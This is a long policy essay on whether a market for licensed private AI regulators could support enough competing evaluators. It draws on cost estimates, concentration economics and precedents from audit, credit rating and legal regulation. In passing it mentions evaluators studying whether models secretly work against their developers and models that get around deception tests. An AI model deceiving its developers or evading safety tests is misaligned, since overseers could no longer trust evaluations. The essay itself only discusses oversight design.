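Few organisations could apply for a licence soon. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues counted "a small number of specialized private evaluators", such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. There were also a few government bodies, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. Many of the private evaluators concentrate on one kind of danger, as SecureBio does on biological risks and Irregular does on security.

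They are also small. METR, founded in 2022 by former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes, had 20 employees in early 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data.

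OpenAI followed in November 2026 with agreements covering four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how they split the work. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

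OpenAI has four outside evaluators, but each does a different job, and none could easily replace another. At Anthropic, METR is so far the only evaluator with the highest level of access. SecureBio has a narrower role there and needs the company's permission to publish. A developer that wanted to replace its evaluator might therefore not find an equally good one.

Money is part of the difficulty. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, and quotes the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay for their work. Irregular, one of the exceptions, is a business that raised $80 million from investors in 2025. A law that made developers buy oversight would give the others income, though they might have to change a great deal to live on fees.

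The budget of a new think tank that promotes auditing, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), gives a rough idea of costs. AVERI wanted $13 million to employ 14 people for two years, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). That comes to about $460,000 per person per year, and at that rate $30 million would pay for around 65 people for a year. AVERI doesn't carry out audits, so a regulator that also had to buy computing power and secure testing facilities could employ fewer people with the same money.

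Private regulators may find it harder to recruit qualified staff than to pay them. Barnes has said that METR struggles to find enough researchers even though it has raised new funds, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Few people understand both AI and governance, and developers often make them generous offers. Many of these experts also own shares in the companies they would be judging. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone who directly holds shares in a company from leading its audit. They would still let these shareholders help if they disclosed their holdings, because excluding them could leave too few auditors.

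To find more auditors, the paper suggests that academic researchers could train for the work and do it part-time. Accounting firms, law firms and companies that test computer security could also join teams with AI specialists. The paper warns that if governments demand more audits than good auditors can carry out, some auditors will cut corners. Employees of METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from a larger auditing industry, helped write the paper, but this warning does little to serve that interest.

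There may be too few private regulators to serve developers at first, but later too few developers to keep them all in business. A government that responds to the initial shortage by training hundreds of auditors and licensing ten firms could see eight of those firms close within a few years.

### What happened when Europe tightened its licences

The European Union already has something close to a regulatory market for medical devices. Manufacturers of devices riskier than a simple bandage generally need a certificate from a notified body, usually a private organisation that a national authority has approved to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses which body to hire and pays its fees.

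In 2010, French officials found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system. The EU introduced tougher checks on notified bodies, then passed a regulation in 2017 that made all of them reapply under stricter rules.

Europe had around 80 notified bodies for medical devices in the early 2010s and fewer than 60 when the regulation passed. Only 20 had qualified under the new rules when they took effect in May 2021. The number rose to 36 by early 2023 and about 50 by 2025.

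Long queues formed in the meantime. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications by October 2022 and received 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission. Getting a certificate often took more than a year, and a manufacturer that wanted to change notified body had to find another with spare capacity. About 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, to keep thousands of devices from dropping off the market.

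The stricter European rules made it slower and more expensive to qualify as a notified body, and some organisations gave up or failed. A lack of clients was not the cause, since Europe has thousands of device manufacturers. A market for AI regulators could have this problem on top of a shortage of clients. Every requirement that a government adds to the licence raises a regulator's fixed cost, and so the number of clients it needs. The government may be right to add requirements, since the old European rules let a dangerous implant through, but it should expect fewer regulators if it does.

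The FRONTIER Act's one-year grace period could help prevent a queue like Europe's, but it would start as soon as one licensed IVO had room for one client. If that IVO then filled up and no other had qualified, the remaining developers would face fines for failing to hire an IVO that had no room for them. A safer rule would start the grace period only once at least two IVOs together had room for all the covered developers.

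### Four ways to make the market bigger

Governments could license regulators across borders, as Hadfield and Clark propose. If the developers are the same companies everywhere, this helps only by giving regulators more work per developer. If extra countries raised a regulator's margin per developer from $10 million to $15 million, six developers could support three regulators on the earlier figures. But each regulator would also have to win and keep more licences. If that raised its fixed cost from $30 million to $40 million, the number of regulators would fall back to two.

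Hadfield and Clark also suggest mutual recognition, in which one country accepts tests that a private regulator carried out under another country's rules. That would save regulators the cost of repeating tests, but they would also lose some of the fees they could charge for repeating them.

New clients would have to come from places with frontier developers, above all China, which Brundage and colleagues single out as having many frontier systems and little outside assessment. But this kind of oversight requires access to a company's most sensitive secrets, and it's hard to imagine Washington and Beijing both giving the same firm that access. A Chinese market would probably support Chinese regulators and leave the American market as thin as before.

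Covering deployers looks more promising, because there are far more of them than frontier developers. Deployers are companies that use AI systems in their own work, such as hospitals, banks and insurers. The market for checking AI in general is already large. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 government study that found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in Britain, 84 of them specialists. The 524 firms employed more than 12,500 people, or about 24 each on average.

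Much of this work has little in common with testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, on a client in the car industry that wanted to know whether an AI system would distract drivers. Her company had to invent a test because no standard one existed. A firm that is good at this may know nothing about toxins. Big companies also tend to call one of a few well-known evaluators because they have no reliable way to judge the rest, so the extra business might not reach many others.

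Even so, a partial overlap would help. If work for deployers paid for $10 million of a regulator's $30 million fixed cost, the regulator would need only two frontier clients instead of three, and six developers could support three regulators. Each regulator would also depend less on any one developer. The FRONTIER Act offers a small overlap of this kind. Its yearly compliance audits would extend to frontier developers with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. An IVO could also do those audits if the licensing rules allowed it.

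A government could also issue a separate licence for each type of risk, so that one regulator handled biological weapons and another handled cyberattacks. A small firm like SecureBio could then enter the market without learning about the other risks. But each regulator would also earn less in fees. If a biology regulator had a third of the fixed cost and earned a third of the margin, it would still need three clients, and there would still be room for only two such firms. There would be room for more regulators of each risk only if specialists could do the job more cheaply than one firm that does everything, and separate firms would each need their own managers, lawyers and secure offices.

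Splitting up the licence could also cause regulators to miss dangers. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one part of it, since a model that looks safe in a test may be dangerous if the company guards it badly. Somebody would therefore have to combine the different regulators' findings.

Subcontracting lets a firm hire specialists while staying in charge. The FRONTIER Act allows this, but the IVO remains fully responsible for the assessment, and the subcontractor is bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules. An IVO could pay a biology laboratory for each job instead of running its own all year. If that cut its fixed cost to $15 million and its margin to $7.5 million per client, it would need two clients to break even, and six developers could support three IVOs.

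Those three IVOs might all hire the same laboratory, though, because there are so few laboratories. They would then compete mainly on how well they managed the work, and a mistake at the laboratory could affect every developer's assessment. Brundage and colleagues also mention that a lead auditor could become a "front" for a subcontractor that does all the real work. On the other hand, a developer that disliked the laboratory's findings couldn't escape them by changing IVO. A government that cared more about strict testing than low fees might be happy with competing IVOs that shared a single laboratory, as long as it supervised the laboratory directly.

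## Will one regulator come to dominate?

Even if developers can pay for several regulators, they may not spread their business among them. A regulator that gets ahead early gains experience, a reputation and money that help it win more clients, and it could end up serving nearly the whole industry.

### How a lead grows

A regulator learns from each assessment. If it has tested four developers' models for signs of deception, it has seen which tests found them and which ones the models got around. A rival with one client has seen much less. Confidentiality clauses may stop the more experienced regulator from telling one client about another, but its staff will still use what they have learned when they design the next test.

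Reputation also helps the leading regulator. If something goes wrong, it is easier for a manager to defend hiring the best-known regulator than hiring a new one. Officials may likewise be more willing to license a regulator that several other countries have already approved.

The best researchers want to work on the most advanced models, so a regulator with more frontier clients can recruit them more easily. METR, whose staff already work closely with both Anthropic and OpenAI, can offer a new employee access that a start-up can't.

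Finally, the leader can spread the cost of its methods over more clients. Suppose a good automated testing system costs $24 million a year to build and maintain. That comes to $6 million per client for a regulator with four clients and $12 million for one with two. The larger regulator can charge less for the same system, or charge the same and build a better one.

These advantages can fade. Results from a two-year-old model may be little help in assessing the latest one, and a few senior researchers could leave to start a rival and take much of the firm's know-how with them. A lead probably lasts longest when methods change slowly and clients rarely switch regulators.

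### Why a larger market may not hold more regulators

Hadfield and Clark's hope that a global market would make a monopoly less likely assumes that regulators' fixed costs stay the same as the market grows. The economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) showed why they might not. It studied costs that a firm has to pay to compete and can't get back if it leaves.

In some industries, technology largely determines these costs. A salt producer needs a plant of a certain size, and shoppers don't much care whose salt they buy, so a bigger market has room for more plants. In other industries, firms decide how much to spend on attracting customers. A soft drink company can always advertise more, and a bigger market makes that worthwhile. Its rivals have to keep up or leave, so the cost of competing rises with the market.

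A simple version of Sutton's model has N identical firms sharing a market in which customers spend a total of S. Each firm chooses how much to sell, and earns S/N² before it pays its fixed cost, F. Firms keep entering until these earnings only just cover the fixed cost:

**S/N² = F**

If F is always $30 million, a market worth $270 million a year supports three firms, because 270 divided by three squared is 30. A market four times as large supports six firms rather than twelve, because prices fall as more firms enter.

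Now let each firm choose how much to spend on quality, and suppose that raising quality by 1 per cent raises its fixed cost by β per cent. Firms stop spending when a little more would cost as much as it brought in. Combining that condition with the one above gives:

**N + 1/N − 2 = β/2**

The number of firms the market can support doesn't depend on its size, S. If β is 8/3, the market supports three firms, however much customers spend. If quality is cheaper to improve and β is 1, it supports only two, because firms have more reason to try to outspend one another.

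| Developers' total spending per year | Regulators, if each one's fixed cost stays at $30 million | Regulators, if they compete by spending on quality (β = 8/3) | Fixed cost of each regulator in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $270 million | 3 | 3 | $30 million |
| $1,080 million | 6 | 3 | $120 million |
| $2,430 million | 9 | 3 | $270 million |

Sutton compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could have many small producers in industries that advertised little, but a few firms kept a substantial share of even the largest markets in industries that advertised heavily. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) extended the test to research spending and confirmed most of his predictions. *Does Sutton apply to supermarkets?* (Ellickson, 2007) found a similar pattern in the United States, where a handful of supermarket chains took most of the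 sales in markets of very different sizes.

AI regulators would probably compete by outspending each other, more like soft drink companies than salt producers. Hadfield and Clark want a market because they expect regulators to invest in better methods, and a developer would pay more for a test that took one night instead of six weeks. If more countries joined, winning a client would be worth more and regulators would spend more to win it. The world might then still have only three regulators, each richer than before. Their tests could be much better, but a government that wanted to replace a bad regulator would have only two others to choose from.

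Sutton's argument implies a minimum level of concentration, but not that one firm will take the whole market. Three or four regulators might be enough for healthy competition. His later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), also explains why some industries spend heavily on research and still have many firms. According to *Technological concentrations*, a review in Times Higher Education, much depends on how far a firm can benefit from its research. Makers of flow meters, one of Sutton's cases, do a lot of research, but a better meter of one type doesn't replace the other types, which suit different uses.

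One regulator is more likely to dominate AI if the best testing methods are general rather than specialised. A regulator that spends heavily on biology experiments won't attract developers who need a cybersecurity test. But if somebody builds an AI system that can test other AI systems for every kind of danger, its owner could take clients from all the specialists at once.

### Measuring concentration with six clients

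Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage market share and add the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the index rises when the largest firm takes market share from the others, even if the number of firms stays the same.

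If six developers paid equal fees and three regulators had two clients each, each regulator would have a third of the market. Each would add about 1,111 points to the index, for a total of about 3,333. The table gives the index for other ways of dividing the clients.

| Clients per regulator | HHI | Income a regulator loses when one client leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,667 | All of it |
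| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2,222 | Half for the largest, all for the others |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3,333 | Half |
| 3, 3 | 5,000 | A third |
| 4, 2 | 5,556 | A quarter for the larger, half for the smaller |
| 5, 1 | 7,222 | A fifth for the larger, all for the smaller |
| 6 | 10,000 | A sixth, but the client has nowhere else to go |

Under their December 2023 merger guidelines, American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the same threshold they used before 2010 (Quillian and Nabili, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*, 2025). The Trump administration kept the guidelines (Vedder, *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden Era Merger Guidelines*), and they were still in use in the third quarter of 2026 (Mondaq, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). The agencies use the threshold to judge mergers, so a regulator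 that pushes the market above it by winning clients breaks no rule.

With six equal developers, the concentration index stays below the 1,800 threshold only if each developer has its own regulator. Each regulator would then depend entirely on a single client and would find it hard to fail that client's model.

More developers would help, but the market would need far more than the five to eight that the FRONTIER Act might cover. At least six regulators must share a market for it to score below 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of concentration. If each regulator needs three clients to break even, that means 18 developers. If each needs seven, to keep every client below 15 per cent of its fees, the market needs 42.

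The frontier market will therefore look highly concentrated by the usual standard, whatever the government does. A more useful test may be whether the other regulators could take over the largest one's clients. They probably could if three regulators had two clients each, but not if one had five and another had one, although both markets are far above the threshold for high concentration.

### Auditors and credit rating agencies

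Company auditing has hundreds of large clients, but a few firms still dominate it. In 2024 the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audited 87 per cent of the companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. They earned 98 per cent of the fees, according to *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator.

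However, no single auditor dominates. PwC, the largest, earned 27 per cent of FTSE 350 fees. The four firms' shares give an HHI of about 2,400, which is above the American threshold but well below the score for three equal regulators.

Smaller auditors have won a larger share of audits, mostly from smaller clients. The FRC also tracks a wider group of "public interest entities", which includes other listed companies, banks and insurers. Firms outside the Big Four did 22 per cent of these audits in 2020 and 40 per cent in 2024, but earned only 9 per cent of the fees. In the FTSE 350, all 29 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another. The FRC warns against reading too much into a single year, since companies have few chances to switch. But it says that even the larger mid-sized firms struggle to compete with the Big Four's scale, deeper expertise and access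 to investment.

A new IVO could not start with small companies and work its way up, as a new auditor can, because the FRONTIER Act would make only the largest frontier AI developers retain an IVO. A new IVO's first client would have to be one of the most complicated and closely watched companies in the world.

Mergers also helped create the Big Four. The world had eight leading accounting firms until 1989, when two mergers left six. Another merger in 1998 left five, and the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four. The audit market fits Sutton's prediction of a few large firms, but that doesn't show that spending on quality was the cause.

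Credit rating is more concentrated. S&P had 49.5 per cent of outstanding ratings, according to Jim Hamilton's blog (2020), which cites the 2019 staff report of the agencies' supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A press release from Egan-Jones, a small rival, cites a later SEC report that gives S&P 50 per cent and Moody's 31.7 per cent of 2.11 million ratings. Fitch has most of the rest. The S&P and Moody's shares alone would give the market an HHI of about 3,500.

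In 2006 Congress made it easier for new rating agencies to register, but the three largest still had 96 per cent of all ratings in 2012, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012). Investors' own rules are one possible reason. An opinion piece in Open Banker complains that CalPERS, the largest American public pension fund, accepts only S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programmes. A company that wants to sell bonds to those programmes has to hire one of the three, even if a smaller agency does better work. An insurer or government department could shut out a new AI regulator in the same way, by accepting reports only from established ones.

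Open Banker also objects to how the SEC measures the market. The SEC counts all outstanding ratings, including those on old bonds, so an agency that wins a lot of new business may still look small. In the second quarter of 2026, Fitch was the top agency for ratings of both mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities (Bancroft, 2026, *Fitch Retains Top Ranking in MBS & ABS Ratings in 2Q*). Kroll, a much younger agency, has also led in mortgage-backed securities (Inside Mortgage Finance, *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS*). A specialist can evidently beat the market leader in one line of business, which is encouraging for firms like SecureBio.

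### Delaware's long lead

American companies can incorporate in any state, wherever they do business, and that state's law then governs disputes between managers and shareholders. Delaware has attracted more than half of all public companies. It earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year from their franchise taxes, so other states might seem to have a strong reason to compete.

In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (2002), Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar argued that most states other than Delaware earned little from incorporations and made no serious effort to earn more, for example by building a business court as good as Delaware's. Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani reached a similar conclusion in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (2002). About 85 per cent of the public companies that had incorporated outside their home state had chosen Delaware. A rival state would have had to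 spend years building courts and expertise, and Delaware could have copied any improvement that began to attract companies.

Delaware also has a large body of past court decisions, which helps lawyers predict how a judge will rule. An AI regulator's past assessments could likewise help developers predict roughly what it will require, which would make it more appealing to them. Investors also have little reason to fund a newcomer if the leading regulator can copy its best test within months. Patents or trade secrets might protect a new method, but they would keep it from developers who use other regulators.

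Delaware's lead has recently looked less secure. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and Tesla moved to Texas that June. Dropbox and Roblox later left for Nevada, and Coinbase for Texas. Delaware responded in March 2025 with a law that made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals involving a controlling shareholder. Most large companies have stayed, but the departures show that clients can leave a dominant supplier once somebody offers a serious alternative. The reasons for leaving are less reassuring, because many critics thought Delaware's courts had become too hard on managers and founders, and Delaware tried to keep companies by giving them more of what they wanted.

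### When the government can't afford to revoke a licence

In March 2002 federal prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, for obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Clients left quickly. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the business.

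Andersen had audited more than 2,000 American public companies. They could all find new auditors because four other firms of about the same size were able to take on the clients and many of Andersen's staff. The next time a giant auditor got into trouble, only three others remained.

That happened in 2005, when KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade about $2.5 billion in tax. Prosecutors did not indict the firm. Instead, KPMG paid $456 million, accepted an outside monitor and gave up part of its tax business. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said that convicting an organisation could hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. The two cases differed in other ways, including KPMG's admission of wrongdoing. But another collapse would have left large companies with three auditors, and fewer once they ruled out those with conflicts of interest.

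An AI regulator with most of the market would have similar protection. If three regulators have two clients each and the government closes one, the others each have to take on one more client, or 50 per cent more work. If two regulators have four and two clients and the government closes the larger, the smaller has to serve three times as many clients as before. With a split of five and one, it would have to serve six times as many. It could hire the closed regulator's staff, as Andersen's rivals did, but those staff might include the people whose mistakes led to the closure.

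The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse in one respect, because it would usually make revocation compulsory when the models an IVO had verified fell short. An official who knew that revocation would leave five developers without an IVO and facing daily fines would be under great pressure to decide that the models hadn't fallen short.

Milder penalties remain possible. In January 2015 the SEC barred S&P for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security. That was feasible partly because other agencies could rate those securities in the meantime. A government could similarly bar a dominant AI regulator from testing cybersecurity but let it continue its other tests, if someone else could take over the cybersecurity testing.

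A dominant regulator also spreads its own mistakes. Meta and Google both traced test incidents in 2026 to evaluations run with the same contractor, the AI security firm Irregular. Irregular isn't a licensed regulator and doesn't dominate the field, but so few firms do this work that a fault in one firm's evaluations can affect several developers. If one regulator tested every frontier model, a flaw in its methods could make it miss the same danger in all of them. But a shared supplier can also correct a fault for all its clients at once, if someone notices it.

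### The case for large regulators

Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, argued in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that large auditors have more reason to be honest than small ones. She defined audit quality as the chance that an auditor will both find a problem in a client's accounts and report it. An auditor that hides a problem to please one client risks its profits from all the others if the truth comes out, so an auditor with more clients has more to lose.

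Suppose a regulator that cares only about money finds a serious flaw, and the developer will leave if the regulator reports it. All the regulator's clients are equally profitable, and if the government catches it hiding the flaw, it loses its licence and all of them. With two clients, reporting the flaw costs it half its profits, so it would hide the flaw if it thought the chance of getting caught was below 50 per cent. With six clients, reporting costs it a sixth of its profits, so it would hide the flaw only if it thought the chance was below about 17 per cent. With one client, reporting costs it all its profits, so it has no financial reason to report.

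British audit inspections offer some support. The FRC reports that the largest firms still audit public interest entities better than smaller firms do. The reason may be money and expertise more than independence, and smaller firms may be catching up. CPIA's *Audit quality remains strong in 2026* (2026) notes encouraging progress among smaller firms in the FRC's latest review, which found that 79 per cent of the 116 audits inspected needed no more than limited improvements.

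Arthur Andersen is an obvious counterexample to DeAngelo's argument. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to risk losing Enron to protect its reputation. But Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled the account. The argument works best when the people who decide whether to risk losing a client also bear the firm's losses, so a large regulator may have to take that decision away from the team that works with the client every day.

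Her argument also depends on what happens to an auditor that gets caught. Investors rely on audits, so a company has a reason to drop an auditor that nobody trusts any more. AI developers might care less about whether their regulator is trusted, especially if they hire one mainly because the law requires it. A lenient regulator would then mainly fear losing its licence, and the more of the market it held, the harder it would be for the government to take that licence away.

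## What it costs to change regulator, and which rules lower the cost

Clark and Hadfield want developers to be able to change regulator easily, but some of the tools they hope private regulators will invent could make switching harder. In one of their examples, a regulator builds technology that lets it modify the algorithms in self-driving cars. A company that switched to another regulator would have to replace the old regulator's software in every car.

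### What a developer would pay to leave

The new regulator's staff would need background checks, company laptops and a secure place to work before they could see an unreleased model. Anthropic has arranged this for six METR researchers and would have to do it again for their replacements. METR and the new regulator would then both know Anthropic's secrets.

The new regulator would also have to connect its tests to the developer's systems. Each developer runs its models on its own internal software, so an automated test that works at one company may need rebuilding at another. The old regulator probably owns the tests it wrote, so the developer can't simply pass them to the new regulator.

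The new team then has to learn how the developer's systems work. An experienced team knows which safeguards failed last year and which engineer to ask about them. At AVERI's budget of about $460,000 per person per year, three months of learning would cost about $1.4 million for a team of 12.

A month without an IVO could cost far more, up to $30 million at the FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty, so a careful developer would sign with a new IVO before leaving the old one and pay both for a while. If the change delayed the launch of a major model, the lost sales could exceed all of these costs.

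Changing regulator may also look bad. Investors often take an auditor's sudden departure as a sign that something is wrong with the accounts. Officials might likewise suspect a developer of hiding something when it changes regulator just before releasing a model, even if it only wants a faster service.

### Low first bids

Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) showed that switching costs can give a firm some of a monopolist's power over its existing customers, even when its rivals sell an identical product. Firms know this, so they compete hard for customers who don't yet have a supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey of the research by Joseph Farrell and Klemperer, describes a common pattern in which firms offer bargains early and charge high prices later.

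In an illustrative example with two periods, several identical regulators bid for one developer, which costs $10 million a period to serve. After the first period, the developer can switch regulators at a cost of $3 million.

In period two, no rival can charge less than $10 million without losing money, so leaving would cost the developer at least $13 million, including the $3 million switching cost. The incumbent regulator can charge just under that and make a profit of almost $3 million. All the regulators anticipate this profit, so in period one they bid the fee down to $7 million. The developer pays $7 million and then $13 million, or $20 million in total, the same as if switching were free.

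The developer doesn't lose money overall, but new regulators find it harder to enter the market. Suppose a newcomer in period two can do the same work for $8 million. Hiring it would cost the developer at least $11 million, so the incumbent can keep the client by charging slightly less than that. To be sure of winning, the newcomer would have to do the work for less than $7 million, 30 per cent below the incumbent's cost.

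If only one period remains, the developer may be right to stay with its current regulator, because switching would save $2 million but cost $3 million. Over several periods the savings would exceed that cost, but a new regulator that can't win its first client may not survive that long.

Low first bids also favour regulators with plenty of money. A regulator that signed three clients at $7 million each would lose $9 million in the first period. A business with investors might cover that loss more easily than a small non-profit.

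The first-period bargain also depends on several bidders. If only one IVO held a licence when developers had to sign their first contracts, no rival would bid its fee down. Developers would pay a high fee at the start and still find it expensive to leave later.

Farrell and Klemperer found that switching costs can leave some room for small newcomers. An incumbent with many existing customers may not want to cut its prices to attract new ones, so it leaves them to its rivals. This works when new customers arrive all the time, but a market with five or six frontier developers might gain only one new customer every few years.

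### The client a regulator can't afford to lose

Linda DeAngelo, who argued that large auditors have more reason to be honest, also wrote *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). The paper argues that an auditor has a reason to please a client as long as the profit it expects in later years depends on keeping that client happy. American officials had worried that an auditor who took a new client at a loss would go easy on it to recover the money. DeAngelo thought they had misunderstood the problem, because the auditor has already lost that money whatever it does next, but can still lose the later profit.

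In the example, a regulator that finds a serious flaw at the end of period one stands to lose $3 million if it reports the flaw and the developer leaves. It would have just as much to lose if a government banned low bids by making every regulator charge at least $10 million in period one, because it would still expect to make $3 million in period two. If switching were free, the regulator would make no extra profit in period two and could report the flaw without losing anything.

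This suggests that easier switching would make regulators more independent, but it assumes that a regulator can stop paying for its staff and equipment as soon as a client leaves. An AI regulator with high fixed costs and few clients would fear losing a developer even if switching were free, and free switching would make the developer's threat to leave more believable.

Suppose a regulator requires a developer to install a $5 million safeguard and a rival regulator does not. The developer will install it if switching regulators costs $8 million, but if switching costs $3 million, the developer can save $2 million by leaving.

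If switching regulators would cost a client $3 million, its current regulator can impose up to $3 million of extra costs before the client has a reason to leave. The regulator can use that freedom to demand better safeguards, or to overcharge or spend three months on a two-week review. Cutting the switching cost makes it easier for clients to leave a bad regulator for a better one, but it also makes it harder for a good regulator to say no to them.

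Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, modelled a related market in which companies buy AI systems and can monitor how safe those systems are. With one set of invented numbers, greater portability, which made it easier to change supplier, cut the chance of harm from 37 to 27 per cent. Buyers who could leave had more reason to monitor their suppliers, so the suppliers took more care. Adding independent audits cut the chance to zero.

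The buyers in this model suffer when an AI system causes harm, so they want it to be safe. But an AI developer buying oversight may prefer a regulator that finds fewer problems, in which case portability could make things worse. Developers would behave more like the buyers in the model if they had to pay for the harm their systems caused.

### Making clients change on a schedule

Governments can make switching compulsory. Under mandatory rotation, a company has to change auditor after a fixed number of years. Since June 2016, EU law has generally limited an audit firm to ten years with the same listed company, bank or insurer. Countries may extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit. The old auditor then has to wait four years before it can return.

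The table adds rotation to the earlier example, by requiring the developer to change regulator after period one.

| | Fee in period one | Fee in period two | Switching cost paid | Developer's total | Future profit that depends on pleasing the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free switching | $10 million | $10 million | None | $20 million | None |
| Switching costs $3 million | $7 million | $13 million | None | $20 million | $3 million |
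| Switching costs $3 million, with rotation | $10 million | $10 million | $3 million | $23 million | None |

Rotation costs the developer $3 million more, but its first regulator has no later profit to lose, so it can report a flaw without risking the next contract.

Italy has required listed companies to change auditors since 1975, originally after three three-year terms. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that outgoing auditors charged about 7 per cent more than normal in their final year. Their replacements charged 16 per cent less than the old auditors had, even though they worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal in the first year. Their later fee increases more than made up for the discount.

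Auditors in Italy kept making low first bids because nine years was long enough to recover the money. The study also found that companies' reported earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a change than later, perhaps because the new auditors were still learning.

*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that Italian auditors did their best work in the last of their three terms, when they could not win another. The paper suggests that they had stopped trying to please the client. They had known the client for six years by then, so experience may explain part of the improvement. If the hope of renewal does make auditors lenient, one long, non-renewable term should work better than three short ones. Italy moved to a single nine-year term in 2006.

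Rotation forces clients to leave, but it doesn't give them more firms to choose from. Britain has similar rules, and the FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 all moved from one Big Four firm to another. In a market with fewer firms, a client could have none left to choose. Suppose AI developers had to change regulator every three years and could not return to an old one for four. With three regulators, a developer would have two to choose from at the first change and only one at the second. With two regulators, it would have none at the second change, and the government would have to waive the rule.

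The length of a term is also hard to set for AI. Nine years covers many generations of models, but if developers changed regulator every year, their regulators would always be in the early period when Italian auditors did their weakest work.

### Law firms that can choose their regulator

Law firms in England and Wales can choose who regulates them, which is rare for companies. The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed several approved regulators to oversee these firms, and Clark and Hadfield count this among the more hopeful precedents for their scheme. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) is by far the largest of the regulators. The Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC) specialises in lawyers who handle property sales and the estates of people who have died.

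For years, insurance made it expensive for a law firm to leave the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). A firm that closes has to buy run-off cover, which pays for later claims about its past work. The SRA treated a firm that moved to another regulator as if it had closed, so the firm had to buy six years of this cover. It also had to buy ordinary insurance under its new regulator, even if that policy covered the same past work.

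Peplow, Armstrong and Webb reviewed the market on behalf of the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators. Their report, *Identifying the benefits and risks associated with the changing shape* (2017), found little switching between regulators. The regulators blamed run-off cover, which typically cost about three times a firm's annual premium. CILEx Regulation had already complained in December 2015, in its *Report to LSB Restrictions Created by Run off Insurance*, that the requirement kept firms from moving. It had an interest in easier switching, since it was one of the smaller regulators that firms might have joined.

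The SRA agreed that the cost was a barrier and in 2016 proposed to remove it. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, warned that clients might lose their protection, according to Legal Futures' *Law Society and CLC clash on switching regulators*. The Legal Services Board's *Decision notice* (2017) approved a rule that let a firm leave without buying run-off cover, but only if its new regulator had signed an agreement with the SRA to share information. The new regulator could then check the firm's insurance before accepting the firm. The Board noted that the SRA had not worked out how large the risk to clients was, but saw no evidence that the risk was significant.

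Few firms took advantage of the change. Legal Futures' *Solicitors' firms starting to switch regulator* reported the first five arrivals at the CLC, three of them property practices that had separated from SRA firms. According to figures given to the Law Gazette a few years later, only eight whole firms had left the SRA for the CLC in five years, fewer than one in a thousand of the firms the SRA oversaw. Another 12 had split off their property work, set up a sister company, bought a CLC practice or merged with one.

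The Council for Licensed Conveyancers (CLC) had 223 practices at the end of 2021 and still has around 220, according to Legal Futures' *"Come and join us", CLC tells conveyancing and probate specialists*. The Solicitors Regulation Authority puts its share of the regulated market at around 90 per cent.

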